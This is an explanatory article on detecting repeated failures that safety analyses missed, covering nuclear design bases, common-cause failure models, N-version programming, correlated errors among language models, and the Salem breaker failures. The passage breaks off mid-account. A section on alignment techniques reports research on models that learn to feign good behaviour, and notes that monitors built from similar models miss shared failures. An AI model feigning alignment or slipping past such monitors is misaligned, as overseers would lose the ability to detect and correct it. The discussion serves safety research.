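# Detecting and Reporting Repeated Failures That Safety Analysis Did Not Anticipate

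## What a design basis is, and how a failure can fall outside it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as a nuclear reactor, an airliner, an infusion pump, or the brakes of a car. For the most dangerous of these, regulators approve the design before it enters service, based on a written analysis of what could go wrong and how the system would respond. Unanticipated failures are those that arise in service from a mechanism, at a rate, or in a combination that the analysis lacked or got wrong. They tend to become repeated failures, meaning two or more with the same underlying cause, because every unit of the same design may have the same weakness. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and road transport have each developed ways to detect such failures and laws that require companies to report them, and lawmakers have begun to place similar duties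 on AI developers.

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where "design basis" is the legal name for the core of the approved analysis. A system's design basis consists of the functions, conditions and events that its designers planned for and analysed, together with the limits they used in that analysis.

### How a regulator approves a design

A reactor's designers start from postulated events, which are accidents they assume will happen so that they can work out the consequences. *Accidents and Transients*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives examples such as a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, the ejection of a control rod from the core, and the sudden stopping of the largest coolant pump. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these design-basis accidents, which its glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines as postulated accidents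 that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public.

The designers then work out which safety functions, such as cooling, must survive each event. A core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so if the main supply of water to the steam generators stops, a standby system called auxiliary feedwater has to take over. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, lists what such a system must do. The system must deliver a stated flow of water against a stated pressure within a stated number of seconds, and be able to remove heat for some hours without mains power. The model system has two pumps driven by electric motors and one driven by a steam turbine, in two separate trains. A train (or channel) is one of several redundant sets of equipment that can each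 perform the same safety function.

The trains exist to satisfy the single-failure criterion. Designers must assume that one component fails in addition to the postulated event, and must show that the system still does its job. NEI describes the assumed failure as random and includes any further failures it causes. Damage from the postulated event itself does not count as the single failure. If a burst pipe wrecks one pump, designers must show that the system still works without that pump and with one more failure elsewhere.

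The criterion sets no failure rate. Where regulators also want a number, designers have to predict it. The sociologist John Downer explains how in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). A common requirement for a critical subsystem is a mean time to failure of at least a billion hours. Showing that directly would require running a test unit without failure for more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts to a lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities. If each of two units has a probability of 0.0001 of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption of independence, which no test of a single unit can confirm.

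### Outside the design basis, and beyond it

Section 50.2 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines a design basis as information that identifies the specific functions a piece of equipment has to perform and the values or ranges of values that designers chose as limits. A limit may come from accepted engineering practice or from calculating the effects of a postulated accident.

The design basis is a small part of what a designer writes down, and NEI illustrates its boundary with two examples. The containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, has a design pressure, and the safety analysis relies on the containment holding that pressure to keep radioactive material in. If engineers discover that it would not, the containment is outside its design basis. Auxiliary feedwater pipes also have a design pressure, but the safety analysis relies on the system's ability to remove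 heat. The owner must evaluate and fix a pipe that falls short of its pressure rating, but the system stays within its design basis unless the pipe is so degraded that the system would fail to remove heat.

A beyond-design-basis accident is different from a condition outside the design basis. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. *Beyond Design Basis*, from the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, describes such events as less frequent than those in the design basis, more severe, or both. Both sources are describing events, whereas a condition outside the design basis is a state of the equipment or of the analysis, which can exist before anything has happened. An under-strength containment can stand for decades without an accident to test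 it, which is why US operators must report some of these conditions even when no harm has followed.

For repeated failures, the relevant sense of "outside the design basis" is broader. It includes any condition or failure that the approved analysis does not cover or wrongly rules out. Both senses applied at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The tsunami was a beyond-design-basis event, but even before it struck, the plant's safety assessments had depended, as Downer notes, on a false premise about the independence of its backup generators.

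### Three ways an analysis misses a failure

An analysis of this kind covers a finite list of events. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (NRC, 1999) described a licensing approach consisting of design-basis events, the safety systems that respond to them, and calculations of the consequences. Under the rule then under revision, a plant owner needed the NRC's permission for any change that might create an accident or malfunction "of a different type than any evaluated previously". That test could catch a new hazard if the owner recognised it while planning the change, but not one that had been in the plant unnoticed since construction. The underlying requirements are not a closed set either. The General Design Criteria, the NRC's minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors, still include a statement, in the text that CustomsMobile republishes, that their development "is not yet complete".

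A failure can escape the list in three ways:

- Nobody listed the mechanism. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, cites the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner whose square windows concentrated stress at their corners until the fuselage cracked.
- Engineers listed the mechanism but judged it impossible or far too rare. Boeing and the airlines knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes of the 737, and believed that none could grow to a dangerous length between inspections.
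- Engineers assumed that parts would fail independently, and they did not. At Fukushima one flood disabled backup generators that were supposed to cover for each other, an example of common-cause failure.

The second kind of miss is the hardest to avoid in principle, because no analysis can cover every accident and the NRC's definition of a beyond-design-basis accident explicitly includes a judgement about likelihood. That judgement may soon matter more in the United States. Power Magazine reports that rules the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 would offer risk-informed alternatives to some long-standing prescriptive requirements. Such alternatives rely on estimates of each accident's probability, so a wrong estimate would do more harm.

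### Random wear and built-in faults

Random failures, such as a bearing wearing out or a relay sticking, are unpredictable individually, but engineers can measure a steady rate across thousands of units. A second train gives good protection against them because its relay will probably not stick in the same hour. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification, design, software or procedure, and it recurs whenever its trigger recurs. A spare unit of the same design contains the same fault and will meet the same trigger.

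The single-failure criterion covers random failures, and US practice for digital control systems explicitly separates these from design defects. A table in the NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* places a single malfunction within the design basis and calls for conservative analysis, which uses deliberately unfavourable assumptions. It places a digital design defect beyond the design basis, where the defect is still analysed but a best-estimate analysis with realistic assumptions is enough.

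A broken part does not always show which sort of failure broke it. Metal fatigue looks like ordinary wear. Downer explains that workers on early 737s joined the aluminium sheets with an adhesive tape that gathered condensation if it was too cold and cured too soon if it was too warm. Either fault weakened the bond. An inspector might have blamed the age of one aircraft for damage that had a cause in the way Boeing built many of them.

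### Why a second failure matters

A single odd failure may come from a bad part, a careless repair, or the rare random failure that the analysis predicted. A second failure of the same kind makes a hidden flaw much more likely. In an invented example, suppose engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a fleet has a hidden flaw. A certain failure has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any year if the flaw exists, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it does not. One failure in the first year raises the probability of a flaw to about 50 per cent, and another in the second year raises it to about 99 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two failures would be unrelated without a flaw, and that they are the same failure, which is often disputed.

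The second event also shows that the response to the first did not remove the cause, whatever the operator repaired, replaced or inspected. Two Comet airliners broke up in the first four months of 1954. The first fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why it had broken up until after the second loss.

### Downer's argument that no analysis can be complete

Downer thinks some of these gaps would have stayed open even with better work. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that trivial faults in complex and tightly linked systems will occasionally combine into a catastrophe. Perrow's "normal accidents" are coincidences, and the same combination of stuck valve and hidden warning light may never recur. Downer adds the epistemic accident, which happens because a technological assumption proves false even though engineers had good reason to hold it.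 Epistemic accidents are likely to recur, since other units embody the same false assumption.

His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches. Its engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open safely. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

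But that test fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had imperfect bonds between its sheets and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water seeped into the gaps, corrosion strained the rivets, and a row of cracks too small to notice suddenly joined into one that the straps could not stop.

Downer argues from this that every test simplifies the real world, so somebody has to decide which features matter enough to reproduce, and that decision relies on the theory the test is meant to check. The resulting error is harmless in most engineering, but a slight mismatch between the test and the world is enough to invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours. No procedure can prove that all the mismatches have been found, so some false beliefs will survive any programme of testing.

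This argument is persuasive about analysis in general, but much harder to apply to a particular accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted Aloha's maintenance programme, and Downer accepts that knowledgeable readers may prefer a more conventional account than his. He foresees companies claiming that an accident was epistemic to escape blame, and has no simple rule for telling when the claim is honest. He also does not claim that most accidents are epistemic. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 to a simple and preventable error.

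An incomplete analysis can still be good enough if problems the tests missed show up in service before many people are hurt. Downer himself makes this point in *The Aviation Paradox*. He argues that airliners are about as reliable as regulators predict, but not because of the test-and-multiply calculation. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and the aircraft fly for enormous numbers of hours, so the lessons investigators draw from accidents and near misses still apply to the next aircraft. After Aloha, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue and how they inspect for it.

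The reply works only where there is enough service to learn from. Concorde was a radical design, and only 14 entered service. By Downer's count, they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, compared with 232 million for the 737, and a single crash made Concorde statistically far less reliable than conventional airliners. Reactors also offer limited experience, since only about 400 were running in 2011, in so many variants that experts could dismiss the lessons of Fukushima as irrelevant to other plants. Serious reactor accidents have happened far more often than official assessments predicted. Downer cites one estimate of a meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years.

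Large numbers are not enough either, because investigators also have to find the cause. They could examine Flight 243's torn metal because the plane landed. Downer believes that if it had vanished over the ocean, other 737s would surely have failed the same way.

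## How one cause defeats redundant parts, programs and AI models

A second set of safety equipment protects a plant only if it still works when the first has failed. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant parts from one shared cause, such as the flood that disabled the backup generators at Fukushima. In a system with good redundancy, these failures usually add more to the calculated risk than unrelated failures that happen at the same time, because duplication already makes such coincidences very rare. Much the same applies to computer programs that vote on an answer and AI models that check each other's work, although the shared cause in those cases is usually a mistake in design or training.

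### Root cause, coupling factor and timing

Engineers who follow the NRC's guidance look for a root cause and a coupling factor in a common-cause failure. The root cause is the reason each part failed, such as dirt in a pump's lubricating oil. The coupling factor is what the parts share that exposed them all to that cause. Dirty oil in a single pump is an ordinary failure, but if a technician filled two pumps from the same drum of dirty oil, the shared drum is the coupling factor.

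Redundant parts can share their hardware (the same design, manufacturer or batch), their operation (the same crew, procedure or test schedule) or their environment (the same room, cooling water or power supply). At the Salem plant in 1983, two breakers with the same design and poor maintenance both failed to open. At Byron in 2012, a single fault in the grid supply reached both safety trains.

A plant owner can make the root cause rarer by filtering the oil or raising the flood wall, or can weaken the coupling by buying a second make of pump or putting the generators in separate buildings. Weakening the coupling also works against causes nobody has thought of. A wall between two generators will contain a fire, a burst pipe or a flying piece of metal, even if its builder didn't know which to expect. But each measure weakens only one kind of coupling. The wall doesn't protect against a design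 error in both generators, and two makes of pump will still stop together if debris blocks their shared water intake.

Two failures defeat a system only if they overlap, but they do not have to start together. In standby equipment, failures often remain hidden until someone runs a test. Suppose crews test each of two standby pumps every four weeks. If they test both on the same day, a shared fault that appears the next day can stay hidden for almost four weeks. If they alternate the tests, two weeks apart, a test will expose the fault in one pump within two weeks, and the crew can find it in the other if they check that pump too. Alternating the tests also makes it less likely that one tired crew will make the same mistake on both pumps.

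Too few of these events happen at any single plant for its operators to learn much from them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore runs the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), through which national organisations pool their records for pumps, valves, diesel generators and other components. Analysts record the root cause, the coupling factor and how the operator found the fault. They also grade the damage to each component, the time between the failures, and their own confidence that the cause was the same. The grades are useful because most of the events did not disable a whole group. If the same bearing is wearing out in four pumps but has stopped only one of them, that is a warning that a count of complete failures would leave out.

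### The beta-factor and alpha-factor models

The simplest way to put shared causes into a risk calculation is the beta-factor model. The analyst divides the failures of each part into those with a cause of their own and a fraction, beta (β), whose cause disables every part in the group. If p is the probability that a pump fails when the plant needs it, two redundant pumps both fail with a probability of about

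βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two redundant pumps fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If instead 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from shared causes that disable both, those causes disable both pumps on 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, or 5 in 10,000. Each pump also fails independently on 0.0095 of demands, so independent failures disable both on 0.0095 × 0.0095 of demands, or about 0.9 in 10,000. The total is about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the figure for fully independent pumps.

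A third pump would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing them all to one in a million. With a beta of 5 per cent, however, the chance falls only from 5.9 to about 5.0 in 10,000, because the shared causes disable the third pump too. The owner would do better to keep two pumps and reduce beta to 2 per cent, which would lower the chance to about 3 in 10,000.

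With three or more parts the beta-factor model is crude, because real shared causes often disable some of the group and spare the rest. The alpha-factor model keeps track of this. For a group of m parts, the analyst counts the past events in which exactly one part failed, exactly two failed, and so on up to m. Each alpha is the share of all events that had a given number of failures:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

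In an invented example, groups of three pumps have 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 events, two failed in 3 events, and all three failed in 2 events, so the alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events involved 107 pump failures (95 + 6 + 6). Twelve of these had a shared cause, and 6 of those 12 occurred in events that disabled the whole group. If a pump fails on 1 demand in 100, a shared cause disables all three on 0.01 × 6/107 of demands, or about 5.6 in 10,000. Under the beta-factor model, all 12 shared-cause failures count as disabling the whole group, which gives about 11 in 10,000, twice as high.

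Both models predict from records of past events, which contain few of the shared-cause failures that matter most. Suppose an operator has seen 100 pump failures and none had a shared cause. The true share could still be 3 per cent, since a run of 100 unshared failures would then occur about one time in twenty. At that share, both pumps would fail on about 3.9 demands in 10,000, nearly four times as often as if they failed independently.

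More data would narrow that range but would not account for causes absent from the data. A beta for diesel generators averages over the dirty fuel, bad wiring and maintenance errors that affected past generators. Because beta is multiplied by p, an owner who halves a generator's ordinary failure rate also appears to halve the danger from shared causes. But the danger from a tsunami does not depend on how reliably the generators start on a normal day. The fitted value is a reasonable estimate if the next plant resembles the old ones, but it offers very little guidance about a new design with a new kind of flaw.

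### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software does not wear out, so nearly all of its failures are systematic, and a spare copy has the same faults as the original. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some supporters thought that voting would reduce the testing each version needed, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

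All this relied on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test that assumption, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, apply 15 geometric and other conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work together, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation.

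A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth, the reference program, which had been through several million tests in earlier work. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

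Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007, according to Knight and Leveson's later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If 27 programs failed independently at that average rate, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would be about one in eight trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

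Voting in groups of three still cut the average failure rate about seventeenfold, to 0.00004. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0000015, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than twenty.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

The students had not copied from each other, and many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated, sometimes occurring in different parts of the programs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. If some inputs are harder than others to handle correctly, programs written independently will tend to fail on the same ones.

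Competent people could write many different programs for the same specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of all these possible programs that fail on x. θ is near zero for an easy input but may be 0.1 or more for one that requires difficult geometry. A program picked at random and run on a random input fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

Now the customer picks two programs independently. On a particular input x, the first fails with probability θ(x) and so does the second, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability, average this over the inputs:

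P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step uses the definition of variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The term (E[θ])² is the answer that independence would give. The variance is added to it, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

It can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose that no program fails on 99 per cent of inputs, which are easy, and that a tenth of programs fail on each of the others. A single program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. In fact they both fail on 1 per cent × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The two programs fail independently on any given input, but a failure of the first is evidence that the input was hard, and so that the second is more likely to fail too.

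Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the argument to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The extra term then becomes the covariance between θ_A and θ_B, which can be small or negative. Two versions could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is the theoretical case for requiring teams to use different algorithms instead of only keeping the teams apart.

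### The dispute over the experiment

The main proponent of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" and not his method. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), he described a process with explicit diversity requirements, rules for isolating the teams and protocols for communicating with them. He conjectured that applying it rigorously would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. He and his former students also objected to the experiment's small scale and its acceptance test of only 200 cases.

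Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were an entry check for the experiment. They added that the programs in their experiment failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier experiment by John Kelly, one of Avizienis's students. They conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, so the comparison may overstate how much more reliable their programs were.

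A more important disagreement was about what to count. Avizienis's later study found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its six teams removed before acceptance, and he presented this as a different result. Knight and Leveson objected that a voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often versions fail on the same input, which his study did not report. A NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to Avizienis's, also supported their position. David Eckhardt and colleagues, including Kelly, tested those programs for independence and also rejected it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the paper from that project, likewise treats the question as the degree to which design faults show up as independent failures.

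Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow claim. They had concluded only that their programs did not fail independently, and a second experiment with a stricter process also found that failures were not independent. Neither side had a controlled comparison that could show whether a better process weakens the correlation.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Producing dozens of versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI systems that write code have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding agents running 23 different language models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry check and then ran on a million random inputs.

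More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the programming language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where each program failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

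Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and they conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48 programs. Voting removed isolated faults, but the shared fault remained, so the worst group still failed on 419 inputs and the 95th percentile barely fell, from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups.

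That test used only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of writing the prompt. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30 per cent.

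Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed in different patterns often had the same fault.

Their baseline treats every test for a problem as equally hard, so some of the correlation they measured must come from a few difficult tests. That would weaken a claim that the models reason alike, but it makes no difference to someone relying on the vote, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that a group of programs loses protection on hard inputs whatever makes those inputs hard.

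### Shared errors in machine-learning models

A deployed AI model is a more extreme case than a program with several versions. Every copy has the same learned parameters, so they all have the same defects. Running a thousand copies protects the operator against a crashed server, but not against an input that the model handles badly. Many language models produce partly random output, so two copies may answer the same question differently. A vote among several answers can therefore remove occasional errors, but not an error that the model makes nearly every time.

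Different models also have coupling factors, so using several may not prevent them from failing together. Developers train on overlapping collections of public text and images, use similar architectures, and often start from the same base model, a large general model that other companies adapt to their own tasks. This matters to insurers, which may cover many customers whose models fail in the same week. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, examined three ways this could happen.

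They began with different algorithms trained on the same data. On a set of California house prices, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated. Three of the methods, two of them built from decision trees, had correlations above 0.7 with each other. On a set of small photographs, the results were more mixed, and networks designed for images correlated only weakly with the other types. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models that the team adapted to classify financial news than among the image models.

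Next they trained eight models to predict house prices, using the same algorithm but leaving a different variable out of each. The models that kept the most important variables, location and median income, made the most similar errors. Two companies that build models from slightly different columns of the same public dataset may therefore have almost the same model.

The third test adapted each of several base models to four different tasks. Base models that did well on one set of images tended to do well on the others, and the same was true for three of the four text tasks. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that defects in a base model spread to everything built on it. The evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for the effect of shared data and similar algorithms, which the study establishes well. A correlation between average scores shows that a poor base model leads to poor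 adapted models, but not that those models will fail at the same moment or on the same kind of input. The models were also small, and the team deliberately did not tune them for accuracy.

The largest measurement of shared errors among language models is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The team used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Accurate models agree when both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. The average was 60 per cent on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. It was 42 per cent on the leaderboard with 349 models, where random choice would give about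 13 per cent.

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture, by about seven percentage points in each case on the larger leaderboard. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had announced any connection between them, so a customer could have bought both for diversity without knowing that they provided almost none.

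Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions. People and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, and this happens more often with accurate models. The figures are therefore better evidence that models make the same errors than that those errors have a common origin in training.

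A similar caution applies more strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions that had since resolved. The models' errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. But the paper calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will have identical errors if it doesn't happen. The paper also acknowledges that some of the models may have seen the answers in training.

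Correlated errors matter when many organisations make the same kind of decision. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Not all of the difference is error, since some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer second chances than 20 firms judging independently would offer.

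### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also rely on another kind of redundancy. They use alignment techniques to make a model behave as they intend, but no technique is fully reliable, so they increasingly talk of combining several in layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this depends on the layers failing independently. Ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but with a probability of 0.1 if they all failed in the same circumstances.

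Dung and Mai used the literature and their own reasoning to judge whether each of seven techniques would fail under each of seven conditions. One condition is that a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Others include sudden jumps in capabilities, answers that are no easier to check than to produce, and good behaviour that does not carry over from training to new situations.

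Three techniques that fit easily into current practice all turned out to be vulnerable to these five conditions:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model

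A developer who combines these three gets three layers of protection that share most of their weaknesses. Other combinations are better in theory. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that feigns good behaviour. Representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal patterns associated with a concept such as honesty, is weak against early deception but avoids most of debate's other problems. Still, neither technique guarantees that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, avoids this weakness, but it would probably perform worse, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it.

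These are judgements about possible failures, not measured rates, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are also unsettled. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the result. Dung and Mai's summary table lists no vulnerability to deception or collusion for this technique, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The broad finding about the three common techniques does not depend on that entry, because it follows from all three training the same kind of model with the same kind of feedback signal, which engineers call a coupling factor.

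### When diversity helps

Diverse versions of a program are most useful where a system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310, which used two different programs on separate microprocessors and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could then use backup procedures to fly on and land. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control trains around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Nobody had to know which program was right in either case, and the systems failed dangerously only if both programs gave the same wrong answer at the same time.

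Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, made a related criticism of the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson had counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that only matching wrong answers should count, because when the answers differ the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, which has to act within seconds, but for a railway signal the lack of an agreed answer is an inconvenience.

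Comparing two language models in this way would expose every question that only one of them got wrong. Where both were wrong, it would expose about 40 per cent of cases and pass the rest as correct, judging by the rate of agreement on Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard. It would probably miss more if the two models were similar. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their errors as correct wherever it would have made the same ones. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. A developer who uses a model to monitor closely related models is therefore likely to miss some of the failures they share.

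Using different AI models does not protect against an error in data they all read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that must approve a risky change to a computer system, such as shutting down a copy of a database. The paper counts the smallest number of faults that could affect enough agents to decide the vote. If a change needs three approvals out of five, and three of the agents rely on the same out-of-date monitoring data, that number is one, regardless of which companies made the models. Three copies of one model with separate sources of evidence may be safer against bad data than three different models that share a source, but a defect in the model could still affect all three copies.

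He and Yu, who work for a company in this field, tested the idea with proofs and simulations, not live systems. Using it in practice requires knowing where each reviewer's information comes from, and overlooking a shared database makes a group look safer than it is. Their proofs show that if the number of approvals required stays at three, adding reviewers can never increase the number of faults needed to carry the vote. It may reduce that number, because a bad source could then mislead more reviewers into giving the required approvals.

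## How operators and regulators recognise a repeated failure

A flaw shared by every unit of a design usually appears first as one odd event at one site. Before anyone can recognise it as a repeated failure, a worker must notice that something went wrong and record it. An analyst must then assign the event a cause, usually a code from a fixed list, and look for similar earlier events. Finally, the operator must carry out an extent-of-cause review, a search for other places where the same cause could act. Information can be lost at any of these steps, and at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey it was lost at most of them.

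### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

Salem's reactors shut down when control rods drop into the core. The power that holds the rods up flows through two circuit breakers, and opening either one lets the rods fall. The protection system opens a breaker automatically by cutting the voltage to a small device attached to it, whose lever then pushes the breaker open. When operators shut the reactor down by hand, they also trigger a separate device on each breaker.

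On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 per cent power when it lost an electrical switchboard and, as a result, control of the water supply to its steam generators. The water level fell until the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The shift supervisor decided at about the same moment to shut the reactor down. An operator accidentally pulled the handle off the manual switch, put it back and tripped the breakers. The reactor shut down, and nobody realised that the automatic system had failed.

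Two records could have revealed the breaker failure on 22 February. One was a control-room panel that holds the first alarm of any shutdown, but the crew cleared it without noting the cause, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983). The other was a computer printout of the sequence of events. The inquiry after the shutdown missed the breaker failure. It concentrated on why the operators had intervened, according to a later NRC analysis. The owner restarted the plant. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about 25 seconds later. This time the crew worked out within about half an hour that the automatic system had failed. NRC inspectors arrived the next day, and their questions led the owner to go back to the printout from 22 February.

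Before the events at Salem Unit 1, no US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an account from the NRC office that studied operating data. But individual breakers had already failed at Salem's other reactor. One failed a test in August 1982, and workers replaced a coil. Another failure occurred on 6 January 1983, when a breaker did not open during a real shutdown. The owner blamed dirt and corrosion, then did something close to an extent-of-cause review by having workers clean, lubricate and adjust the same devices on Unit 1, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse.

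That review failed because of paperwork as much as mechanical problems. The work orders classed the breakers as unrelated to safety, so nobody checked the quality of the work, which did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The plant's master equipment list omitted the breakers, and they had received no preventive maintenance since installation. Both breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later, which shows that one success is weak evidence that a part that sticks intermittently will work the next time.

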